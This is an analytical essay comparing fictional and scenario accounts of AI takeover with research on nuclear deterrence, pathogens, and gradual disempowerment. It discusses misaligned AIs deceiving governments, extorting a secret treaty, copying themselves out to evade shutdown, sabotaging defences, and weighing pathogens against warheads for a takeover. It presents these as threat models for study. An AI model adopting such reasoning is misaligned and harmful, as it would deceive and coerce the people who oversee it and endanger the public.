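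Veld calls the AIs more "risk-neutral" than most people. A risk-neutral gambler values a bet at its average payoff, so he values a 10 percent chance of ruling the universe as much as a certain tenth of it. Most people would not stake their lives on those odds. The AIs expect to end up with almost nothing if they do nothing, so attacking is the better choice for them even though it fails nine times out of ten. Threatening to destroy them after a failed attack barely lowers the value of attacking.

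Elara-3's argument has a gap, however. The AIs cannot launch a nuclear weapon, so a nuclear strike on the United States would still need an order from Russian or Chinese leaders, who have the usual human reasons to be afraid. But the AIs can mislead those leaders. Deep-2 might tell Chinese leaders that an American attack is hours away, and a leader who believed it might fire out of fear. Veld writes in his commentary that governments that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 get advice that subtly works against their interests. Elara-3's argument is much stronger for drones and viruses, which the AIs may be able to use without asking anyone.

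The footnote limits its claim to "this instance", and the comparison with AI 2027 supports that limit. Agent-5 had time to be careful about nuclear weapons. Agent-4 began with much the same goals but takes more risks in this scenario because it is running out of time.

### The offer

Agent-4 and Deep-2 now contact Elara-3 without human supervision. They tell it that they have biological and conventional weapons and will use them if they must, but that a settlement would be better for everyone. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space and Agent-4 25 percent, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

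The deal gives the AIs a combined 75 percent of space instead of a one-in-ten chance of everything, so a risk-neutral AI should accept if it thinks the deal has more than about a 13 percent chance of holding. It also gives the AIs a reason to avoid war, which had been their best hope but would now put their share at risk.

The deal looks much worse from the American side. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning a war, fighting would give it 90 percent of space on average, compared with 25 percent under the deal. Veld admits that the AIs ask for more than is "fair". They can in effect extort this because a war would kill people on Earth, whom Elara-3 cares about and they do not, and because Elara-3 would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal.

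A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project blog saw a problem with the threat. To be believed, the AIs have to show Elara-3 that they have the weapons they have been making in secret, but whatever they reveal will help the Americans find and destroy those weapons. They could perhaps reveal some and keep the rest hidden. Veld describes no such demonstration. In the story, Elara-3 already suspected that the weapons existed and takes the message as confirmation.

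The same reader wondered why other countries would sign a treaty without asking why the United States was giving up its lead. Veld's commentary partly answers this. Most leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the AIs that advise them, and they have few alternatives to war. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about an AI arms control treaty.

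### Holding the deal together

All sides have reason to cheat. Elara-3 could become superintelligent and get rid of the others, and Agent-4 could go on building biological weapons. The AIs therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and the secret agreement. Veld compares it to a government, which people obey partly because it protects them from their neighbours. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1.

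Until then, the treaty relies on cruder methods. Countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres, and the United States watches laboratories for signs of new weapons. The economy suffers badly, and some people want to abandon the treaty, but all three AIs advise their governments to keep to it.

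Veld describes no limit on nuclear weapons in 2028, so the Chinese government would still have had its arsenal if it had discovered that its AI had bargained away the government's future. The AIs get through the year by outwaiting the arsenals, because nobody outside Washington knows there is anything to retaliate for. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and the AIs are past the worst of the danger.

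The result counts as an AI takeover, at least in the three quarters of space that people can never recover, because the AIs gained control there against human wishes. People keep Earth and reach other galaxies. The White House agreed to these terms under threat, and nobody else had a say. The AIs did not have to defeat an arsenal, because what they asked for was far away and most of humanity did not know it had been given up.

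In the following decades Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, which learn too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. Veld does not explain why China's leaders neither use their nuclear weapons nor threaten to. This is the only point in the story where a nuclear state loses power to its enemies, and it takes up part of one sentence. Elara-3 is the aligned AI, so the episode also shows that an AI serving one country's interests may still threaten another country's deterrent.

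### The branch Veld did not write

In another footnote, Veld writes that the deal might also have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and a world war would have followed. He finds it hard to predict which outcome is more likely, and chose the version in which the deal holds "in large part because it is more tractable to model". He had considered nuclear command and still preferred this branch, which directly supports the idea that authors avoid nuclear war partly because it is difficult to write about.

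Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, similarly finds the rapid sequence of crises and a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He writes that perhaps the United States would have kept racing and won everything, or perhaps "there really would have been WW3". He takes the treaty seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. Those exercises are useful for finding possibilities, but players know that no real city will be destroyed, and a team that designs both the exercises and the scenarios may build the same assumptions into each.

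The outcome also depends on Elara-3. Veld argues that a race between several companies makes it more likely that at least one of them builds an aligned AI, and he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. In his view, an aligned AI has the advantage that it can tell the truth about itself, and people will support it once they work out which AI to trust. A misaligned AI can break laws without asking permission and can concentrate on areas where causing harm is easier than preventing it. Veld names biology, computer security and psychology as possible examples, and does not mention nuclear weapons. He thinks that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over by these means if Elara-3 had not been about to overtake them.

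Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like AI 2027's alternative ending, in which the United States slows down and a treaty follows. He had borrowed Consensus-1 from AI 2027, but he first tried an ending without it, and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems. He does not know whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or only "a lack of imagination" on his part.

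## Warheads and pathogens compared as weapons for an AI

The two AIs in Veld's scenario have viruses ready but cannot launch a nuclear weapon, and U3, Consensus-1 and Sable all attack with disease. This may be because a pathogen is a better weapon for an AI than a warhead, in which case an author could choose it without having any opinion about deterrence. Even then, governments may still be able to launch their nuclear weapons.

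### RAND's test of three threats

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy in the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by finding one. The team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

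According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report considers three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the decision-makers with alarming messages about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons through a cyberattack. These are ways of seizing an arsenal or provoking its use. The AI doesn't disarm anyone in any of them, which makes sense because RAND was studying what warheads could do to people.

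Vermeer's team then assumed that an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and still did not expect extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Billions might die, but some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

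Pathogens came closer than warheads to threatening extinction. If a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of the people it infects reached all 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors would eventually be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.99995 percent of people. The share of people infected matters even more than lethality. If 1 percent of humanity avoided infection, 80 million people would survive, however deadly the disease was.

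The RAND team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them another way. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The team is more cautious in the passages of its report that The Sociable quotes, writing that it could neither determine whether extinction was likely nor rule it out.

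It also suggests combining the two weapons. A pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors lived. But 99 percent lethality would leave 80 million people. If they lived in groups of 1,000, there would be 80,000 groups, more than six times the number of warheads in existence. The strikes would help only if survivors gathered in large towns, and the AI would first have to seize the arsenals.

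The strongest evidence against the team's hypothesis came from the climate. Some people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this a "true extinction threat", though it says it is unclear how AI would help to cause it.

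U3, Consensus-1 and Sable do not use these gases as a weapon, so the weapons in their stories were probably not chosen for lethality alone. Making hundreds of megatons of anything takes large factories and a long time. Governments that noticed could bomb the factories, and would still have their missiles while the planet warmed. A fast disease would give them much less time to respond.

RAND lists four things an AI would need for any of the three plans. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them, but he thinks developers could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

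### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. More importantly, it argued that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. An AI that gained control this way could kill people later, by any means and over any length of time.

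The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. RAND's calculation, by contrast, concerns the last 0.01 percent of humanity.

But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how a nuclear state would behave, because German troops were already fighting inside the Netherlands and the Dutch could not do comparable damage to Germany. A government with one missile submarine at sea can still destroy dozens of targets after it has lost a city. It might surrender anyway, as some leaders do in Shulman's account, but it would be choosing not to use a powerful weapon.

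A commenter on the Observatory's reply made a different complaint, arguing that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, so a critic of RAND should begin by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that whoever rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. This is a reasonable answer about extinction after a takeover, but it doesn't explain how the AI comes to rule, which is when the nuclear arsenals matter.

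RAND's finding that warheads cannot kill everyone gives an AI little reason to avoid them if it only needs to control humanity. An AI that had seized an arsenal could destroy one city and demand that the other governments surrender. In that case, the argument for using pathogens must depend on something other than how many people they kill.

### What a war destroys and a disease leaves standing

The best candidate explanation for avoiding nuclear weapons is that using them would harm the AI itself. A nuclear war would probably wreck the power stations, transformers, ports and chip plants that keep an AI running, and would burn the cities where many of their workers live. An AI that wanted the world's industry for itself would lose much of it in a nuclear war, whereas a plague would leave the buildings and machines intact.

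An AI that controlled a nuclear arsenal could avoid targeting the sites it needed, but it could not choose where the other side's warheads landed. Pathogens therefore have the greatest advantage over warheads if the AI has seized only some of the world's nuclear weapons, or if it has provoked a war between governments that pick their own targets. Nuclear winter is less of a problem for the AI because it does not need the harvests that soot in the upper atmosphere would ruin, although the soot would also reduce the output of solar panels.

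Machines are no use to an AI if nobody can run them. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

An AI that still depends on human workers could lose more from a plague than from a nuclear war. Suppose a plague kills 97 percent of people, as in Clymer's story, and leaves every machine intact, while a nuclear war destroys half the machines and kills half the people. Suppose also that output is limited by whichever is scarcer, machines or workers to run them. An AI without robots would keep 3 percent of its industry after the plague and 50 percent after the war. With enough robots to do all the work, it would keep everything after the plague and half after the war. These figures are invented, and broken supply chains would make most of these outcomes worse, but the order of the results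 does not depend on the exact numbers.

Pathogens are therefore the better weapon for an AI that has already replaced human labour or can control how many people die. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 meets the first condition by waiting for its robots. Sable meets the second, since its disease works slowly and it decides which patients get a cure. U3 meets neither and has to rely on the equipment stored at its hidden bases. AI 2027 and the Sable story both evidently take into account how the AI would survive the weapon it used. That is a practical reason to choose disease, and it would apply even without nuclear deterrence.

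### Buterin's defences against a plague

The comparison so far assumes that the plague works. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes that the plague Consensus-1 releases at the end would work.

He begins with defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would remove more of a virus from indoor air. With sensors, people could learn within hours that they were infected. Other sensors could detect a previously unknown virus from genetic material in the air. Doctors might also find ways to strengthen the immune system against infections in general.

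A disease's basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A disease dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid warnings by 3 and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could then spread.

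Epidemiologists usually put *R*₀ for measles at 12 to 18. If *R*₀ is 15, cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would lower it to about 0.8, and measles would die out. Cutting it by a factor of 10, the bottom of Buterin's range, would lower it to 1.5, and measles would keep spreading. His conclusion therefore holds only if the reduction is in the upper half of his range and almost everyone has the equipment. An engineered pathogen might also spread more easily than measles or enter the population in many places at once. Buterin argues more convincingly that a virus would struggle to reach the whole world unnoticed if sensors everywhere were looking for unfamiliar ones. Such a network is still mostly a proposal. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an account of RAND exercises on how governments might respond to advanced AI, lists better biological surveillance and early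 warning among the capabilities to build.

Buterin's second argument is that AI 2027 is inconsistent, because the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's stay where they are. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and by 2030 the leading AI can cover forests and fields with factories. He thinks the second-strongest AI in such a world could surely install some lamps, filters and sensors. He also finds it implausible that nobody has a wearable device that makes and injects protection against a new infection as it arrives.

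He does not claim that people would win a biological war with an AI, which would still be extremely dangerous. His defences would leave some threats uncovered, including the mosquito-sized drones that AI 2027 also predicts. But people may not need a complete defence. He argues that an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose would be deterred if its attack was likely to fail even partly.

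Nuclear weapons would make a partial failure much worse for the AI, though Buterin does not discuss them. To retaliate, a government would only have to protect a leader, some command posts and the crews, a few thousand people who could work in filtered air long before everyone else could. Such a precaution might deter an AI like Agent-5, which cares more about reliability than speed. The survivors would also need to know what had attacked them and have communications that the attacker had not corrupted.

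Buterin sets out three conditions of his own. Some of the forces that guard the world's cities and regions must be independent of Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to build defences. He is optimistic about the second condition because AI can find and remove software flaws before release, which he expects to favour defenders in the long run. To meet the third, he wants people, especially political leaders, to have their own loyal AIs to check what more powerful ones tell them.

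### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered the next day. He mainly replies that the story contains no second AI on humanity's side, since neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He had imagined the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all the new technology comes from AIs working together against people. He agrees that a friendly rival could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if it had time to prepare, but he fears that a six-month lag would be too long.

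Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that the takeover in AI 2027 depends on years of building, so being six months behind might not matter much. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI. Veld's scenario, which Kokotajlo later helped with, has almost exactly this arrangement. The misaligned AIs in it also have viruses, but they estimate their chance of winning at only 10 percent.

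Kokotajlo also expects sabotage. Consensus-1 could fund many impressive defensive projects, "except for the ones that would actually work". Davidson thought OpenBrain's staff might catch this by asking human experts for the fifty most promising defences, asking the AI for its own fifty, and becoming suspicious if it had missed a good idea. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo compared the staff to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power. They can see that the company is not doing what outside experts would recommend, but cannot agree on whether this is sinister. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that a whole company demanding defences would have much more influence than a few campaigners. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he was imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees.

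The possibility of sabotage is a good objection to relying on the wearable device, which only a very advanced AI could design, but a weaker objection to relying on filters and ventilation, which people can build themselves. The more serious obstacle to filters and ventilation is that governments may not pay for protection against an attack they do not expect. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, made a similar point in the same discussion when he said that governments did not invest heavily in defences against the next disaster even after Covid-19.

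Kokotajlo concedes that the defences, if they worked, could prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would win the war that followed. He writes that even if France's power grid and networks resisted every hacking attempt, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

But France has nuclear weapons, and in this version it would know who its enemy was. The original plan avoids retaliation because nobody sees an attacker, whereas this one is an open invasion of a nuclear state. Consensus-1 might be able to absorb the French strike or use its undersea drones to sink the submarines first. Kokotajlo doesn't mention either possibility, or the warheads. His was only a quick comment on a website, but the omission suggests that he was comparing armies and industries and did not have nuclear forces in mind.

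AI 2027's lead author also concedes that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the story, perhaps a messy war instead of one biological strike. He says the story has a single decisive plague partly because his team was under pressure "to keep things simple and wordcount low". He still expects people to lose the messier version, because by then the AI has the trust of its company and the US government.

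### Laboratory evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Buterin both assume that a superintelligence could make the pathogen. Present-day systems are a long way from that, but researchers can test how much they help people with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading chatbots of summer 2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

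Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be chance, and with so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without chatbots. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

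Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If 10 out of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with both the internet and a chatbot, though the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because the planned comparison included so few successes. The chatbots often gave wrong answers about specific materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

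The trial is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the models are more than a year old and the participants had to decide for themselves what to ask. An AI attempting a takeover would do the planning itself and could hire experienced scientists, as Sable does when it pays for access to laboratories. The trial is more relevant to plans in which an AI instructs an untrained helper, because it shows that people given expert knowledge on a screen do not quickly gain laboratory skills. In Yudkowsky's 2023 example, the AI avoids part of this problem by ordering some materials by email, but someone still has to handle them when they arrive.

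By September 2026, AI companies were taking stronger precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and computer security tasks. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 and several other models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

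This does not contradict the trial. The models are newer, and a company can treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that novices succeed with it. It also does not bring the takeover stories much closer to reality, because their pathogens are new inventions far more capable than any known weapon. The more relevant test is whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work, and Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on this. MCNAIR wants better evidence on this point. To its knowledge, the newest automated test for that level of capability dates from May 2026, and it asks Anthropic to develop more tests with outside groups, involve more people in them and allow independent assessments of the risk.

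### How strong the case for pathogens is

Pathogens have a well-supported physical advantage over nuclear weapons because they leave power stations, chip plants and data centres standing. This matters most to an AI that can run these facilities without people, which no AI can do in 2026. Pathogens also offer more secrecy, since doctors may need weeks to recognise a new disease and investigators much longer to trace it, whereas nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a natural event. How long an AI could stay hidden depends on the sensors and investigators it faces, and most of the stories make detection easy to avoid.

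The claim that one release would reach nearly everyone has much less support. RAND could not establish it, and Buterin's defences would make such reach harder to achieve even if they performed well below his estimates. The AI would also have to get the weapon right without a full rehearsal. It could run simulations and small experiments, but the first test on billions of people in different climates, with different immune histories, would be the attack itself. A superintelligence might predict the result accurately enough. Takeover stories that rely on a pathogen assume that it can, and no experiment with current systems could confirm or refute this.

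An AI that only wanted control could accept a much less effective plague, as long as the survivors couldn't retaliate. But the submarine crews that made U3 change its plan are among the isolated communities that RAND thought would be hardest to kill, and some of those crews can launch nuclear missiles.

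## Whether the stories assume that deterrence works

Submarine crews who survive a plague can still fire their missiles, but the threat of retaliation might not deter an AI from attacking. The table compares what happens to nuclear forces in the six stories.

| Story | Year | Main route | Ways of dealing with the arsenals | Nuclear forces in the story | Does anyone fire a nuclear missile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
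| Yudkowsky's email example | 2022–23 | Microscopic machinery built in secret | Outwait | Absent | No |
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | 2023 | Hacked servers, robot armies, threats and alliances | Outwait, capture, absorb; briefly disarm | AI may find submarines for its allies to strike | Possibly, if the AI has hidden bases to rebuild from |
| Clymer's U3 | 2025 | A provoked war, then pathogens | Provoke, absorb | Submarine crews would survive the plague | Yes, at Russian cities |
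| AI 2027, race ending | 2025 | Trust, then robots, then pathogens | Capture, outwait; briefly disarm | One reason for the AI to be careful in 2027 | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | 2025 | A slow disease that makes people depend on AI | Outwait | Apparently absent | No |
| Veld, for the AI Futures Project | 2026 | A failed provocation, then a bargain | Provoke, capture, outwait | The AIs cannot break into nuclear command; Russia and China threaten to fire | No |

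Nuclear missiles definitely fly only in Clymer's story, and they do not stop U3. None of the six plots depends on a disarming strike.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the writers believed in deterrence, but that belief combines two claims: that the weapons would survive an AI's attempt to destroy them, and that the threat of using them would stop the AI from attacking. A writer can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a town's police may be too strong for any burglar to overpower, but the town can still have many burglaries because burglars expect to get away.

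### Whether an AI could destroy the weapons first

Suppose ten missile submarines are at sea, about as many as the United States, Britain and China together have out on an ordinary day, and an AI has to destroy every one before its crew can fire. If it has the same chance *p* against each boat and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is *p*¹⁰. That is 35 percent if its chance against each boat is 90 percent, 90 percent if it is 99 percent, and 99 percent if it is 99.9 percent.

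Independence means that success against one submarine doesn't change the chance of success against the next. This is unrealistic, because the attacks would rely on the same sensors and software. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 percent chance of revealing every submarine and a 10 percent chance of revealing none. The AI's chance against each boat is still 90 percent, but its chance of getting all ten is now also 90 percent, instead of 35 percent. But the first explosion might warn the other crews, making each success harder than the last. The calculation also leaves out the Russian, French and Indian submarines, the missiles in silos and on trucks, and any bombers in the air.

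The AI would also have to know its chances. If it thought its chance of success against each submarine was equally likely to be 90 percent or 99.9 percent, its chance of success against all of them would be about 67 percent. It could not sink one as a test to find out which figure was right, because that would start the war.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. To end it, a state would have to disarm its enemy in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from today's systems to superintelligence.

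A disarming strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Fearon counts thousands of steps that could each go wrong, and he does not see how an AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. An air traffic system is also complicated, but people run it every day and can fix what breaks. A cyberattack on military communications would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the crews regained contact.

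The defender can also make the task harder, even without AGI of its own. It can set out decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and give crews random codes printed on paper. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict his choice from his habits, and a navy could choose patrol routes the same way. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon quotes, suggested moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. Against a missile shield, states could build weapons that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use. Fearon admits that some such responses would themselves be costly and dangerous.

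*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is much less confident that the arsenals would stay safe. It suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, and pinpoint mobile launchers. AI could also make missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles, or deceive a government so thoroughly that it did not know what was happening. The paper distinguishes these threats from "subnuclear" weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, which would give one side a huge advantage without affecting the other side's nuclear deterrent.

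They give no probabilities for any of this, and Fearon answers most of the items on their list. Their argument about speed is harder to answer. They describe superintelligence as a way to accelerate all military innovation, and Fearon's countermeasures help only if states adopt them in time. He accepts that how fast states respond would depend on politics and organisation. A new class of submarine also takes years to build.

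Fearon's case is good evidence that the weapons would be hard to destroy, at least in the early years when most of the stories begin. It is weaker evidence about an AI with goals of its own, because he is writing about states that use AGI against other states. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own account. He also considers an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and is not sure what anyone could do about it. Agent-5's capture of the American government in AI 2027 is a milder version of this.

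The difficulty of estimating the odds would also deter some AIs more than others. It should deter the cautious Agent-5, but might not deter Veld's two AIs, which considered a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success.

Ben Zweibelson, in an article from Marine Corps University Press, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. He calls AGI an asymmetric weapon that exceeds even nuclear precedents, and thinks conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage it. He imagines a "phantasmal war" that destroys a society's cohesion. All of Fearon's submarines could survive such a war, so this is hardly an argument against them, but their crews would have no target.

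### What a deterrent threat needs

As the Sable story illustrates, a nuclear threat needs a culprit the state can identify, something the culprit values that the state can reach, and a line clear enough for both sides to know when the attacker has crossed it. The numbers in the following example are invented, and they assume that every warhead survives and that the government will certainly fire once it knows. If the government has a 95 percent chance of identifying a hostile state, a 95 percent chance of recognising in time that the line has been crossed, and the ability to destroy 90 percent of what that state's leaders value, the leaders should expect to lose about 81 percent of it by attacking. If all three figures are 30 percent for an AI, it should expect to lose less than 3 percent.

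An AI can attack without revealing that it is the attacker. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that everyone would notice a large missile strike, whereas whoever was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay unknown. Sable and the AI in Yudkowsky's email example both rely on staying unidentified. Agent-4, in the AI Futures Project scenario, cannot hide its existence once it has written to foreign leaders, so it hides its part in particular acts. When people find out that it has helped criminals, it claims that someone tricked it into ignoring its own rules. After the drone strike in that story, the United States retaliates only against Iran.

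An AI can put what it values beyond the reach of nuclear weapons by dispersing it. Agent-4 leaks itself to public code libraries, file-sharing networks and dozens of underground forums, so a nuclear attack could not erase every copy. It could still destroy much of the hardware Agent-4 needs to run.

Whether a threat to its data centres would deter an AI depends on the AI's goals. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research work, but the collective wants to survive and expand its influence because that helps with everything else it wants. Such an AI would care far more about a threat to all of its data centres than about a threat to one. But Agent-4's data centres are in the United States, so any other government that made this threat would be threatening a nuclear power.

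A threat is hard to enforce against an opponent who advances in small steps. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling uses the example of a disobedient child to explain how one country can wear away another's commitments without starting a war. The child's parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single movement is different enough from the last to make his parents act. Soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A nuclear threat is especially weak against this tactic, because nobody believes that a government would risk its cities over one more small step.

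Mueller notes that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also lets an opponent safely come right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. He thinks some attacks must be subtle or limited enough to carry little risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure in advance which ones.

Agent-5 advances much as Schelling's child does. A government that wanted to deter this would have to choose one step, such as a new economic zone, and threaten nuclear war over it, even though people in authority had approved nearly every step.

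Schelling thought that simple limits were easier to keep. A rule against all poison gas, for example, is clearer than a rule that allows some gas in some places. Nuclear states could agree to keep AI out of launch decisions altogether. Such a rule might stop an AI from seizing the weapons, but the AI could gain control of the economy, the police and the rest of the military without breaking it.

### A takeover with no moment of attack

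*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control without an attack. AI improves a little at a time, and people end up unable to influence what happens to them, even if no system plots against them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, they argue, organisations that keep relying on people will lose to those that do not, and people will lose the influence that came with their work. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens.

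Armed forces are part of the same argument. A government cannot treat the people its soldiers come from too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automating the forces weakens both checks, but governments may do it anyway under the same competitive pressure that Shulman described.

None of the conditions for a deterrent threat holds here. There is no attacker, because thousands of companies and government offices have each made a decision that seemed sensible. The country is now run by its own economy and administration, so any missile aimed at them would hit the country itself. There is also no line that would trigger a strike if crossed. Workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If their share fell to 50 percent and then to 40, it is hard to imagine a president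 threatening nuclear war at 45. The process could continue at the same pace even if every warhead worked and an elected president commanded them all.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of ways AI could cause disaster, also describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent causing a single defining event. It allows for a sudden ending, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A government might then want to retaliate, but even if it found whoever caused that event, it would not have found what had left society so vulnerable to it.

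Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible and could lead to extinction. It would therefore end much as an AI takeover would, although people would have agreed to many of the steps. They expect people to have trouble stopping it even if they notice. A government might try to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

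*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government could try to interrupt it, and nuclear weapons might help by deterring invasion rather than by threatening an AI. Fearon observes that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is minuscule and its population is 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. If he is right, a nuclear state could refuse to automate its economy and fall far behind its rivals without having to fear conquest.

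This would remove only one of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Companies would still compete, and voters might not accept being much poorer than people in neighbouring countries. The country would also have to keep its nuclear forces out of the hands of AI while other countries' armies improved.

### What the plots imply about deterrence

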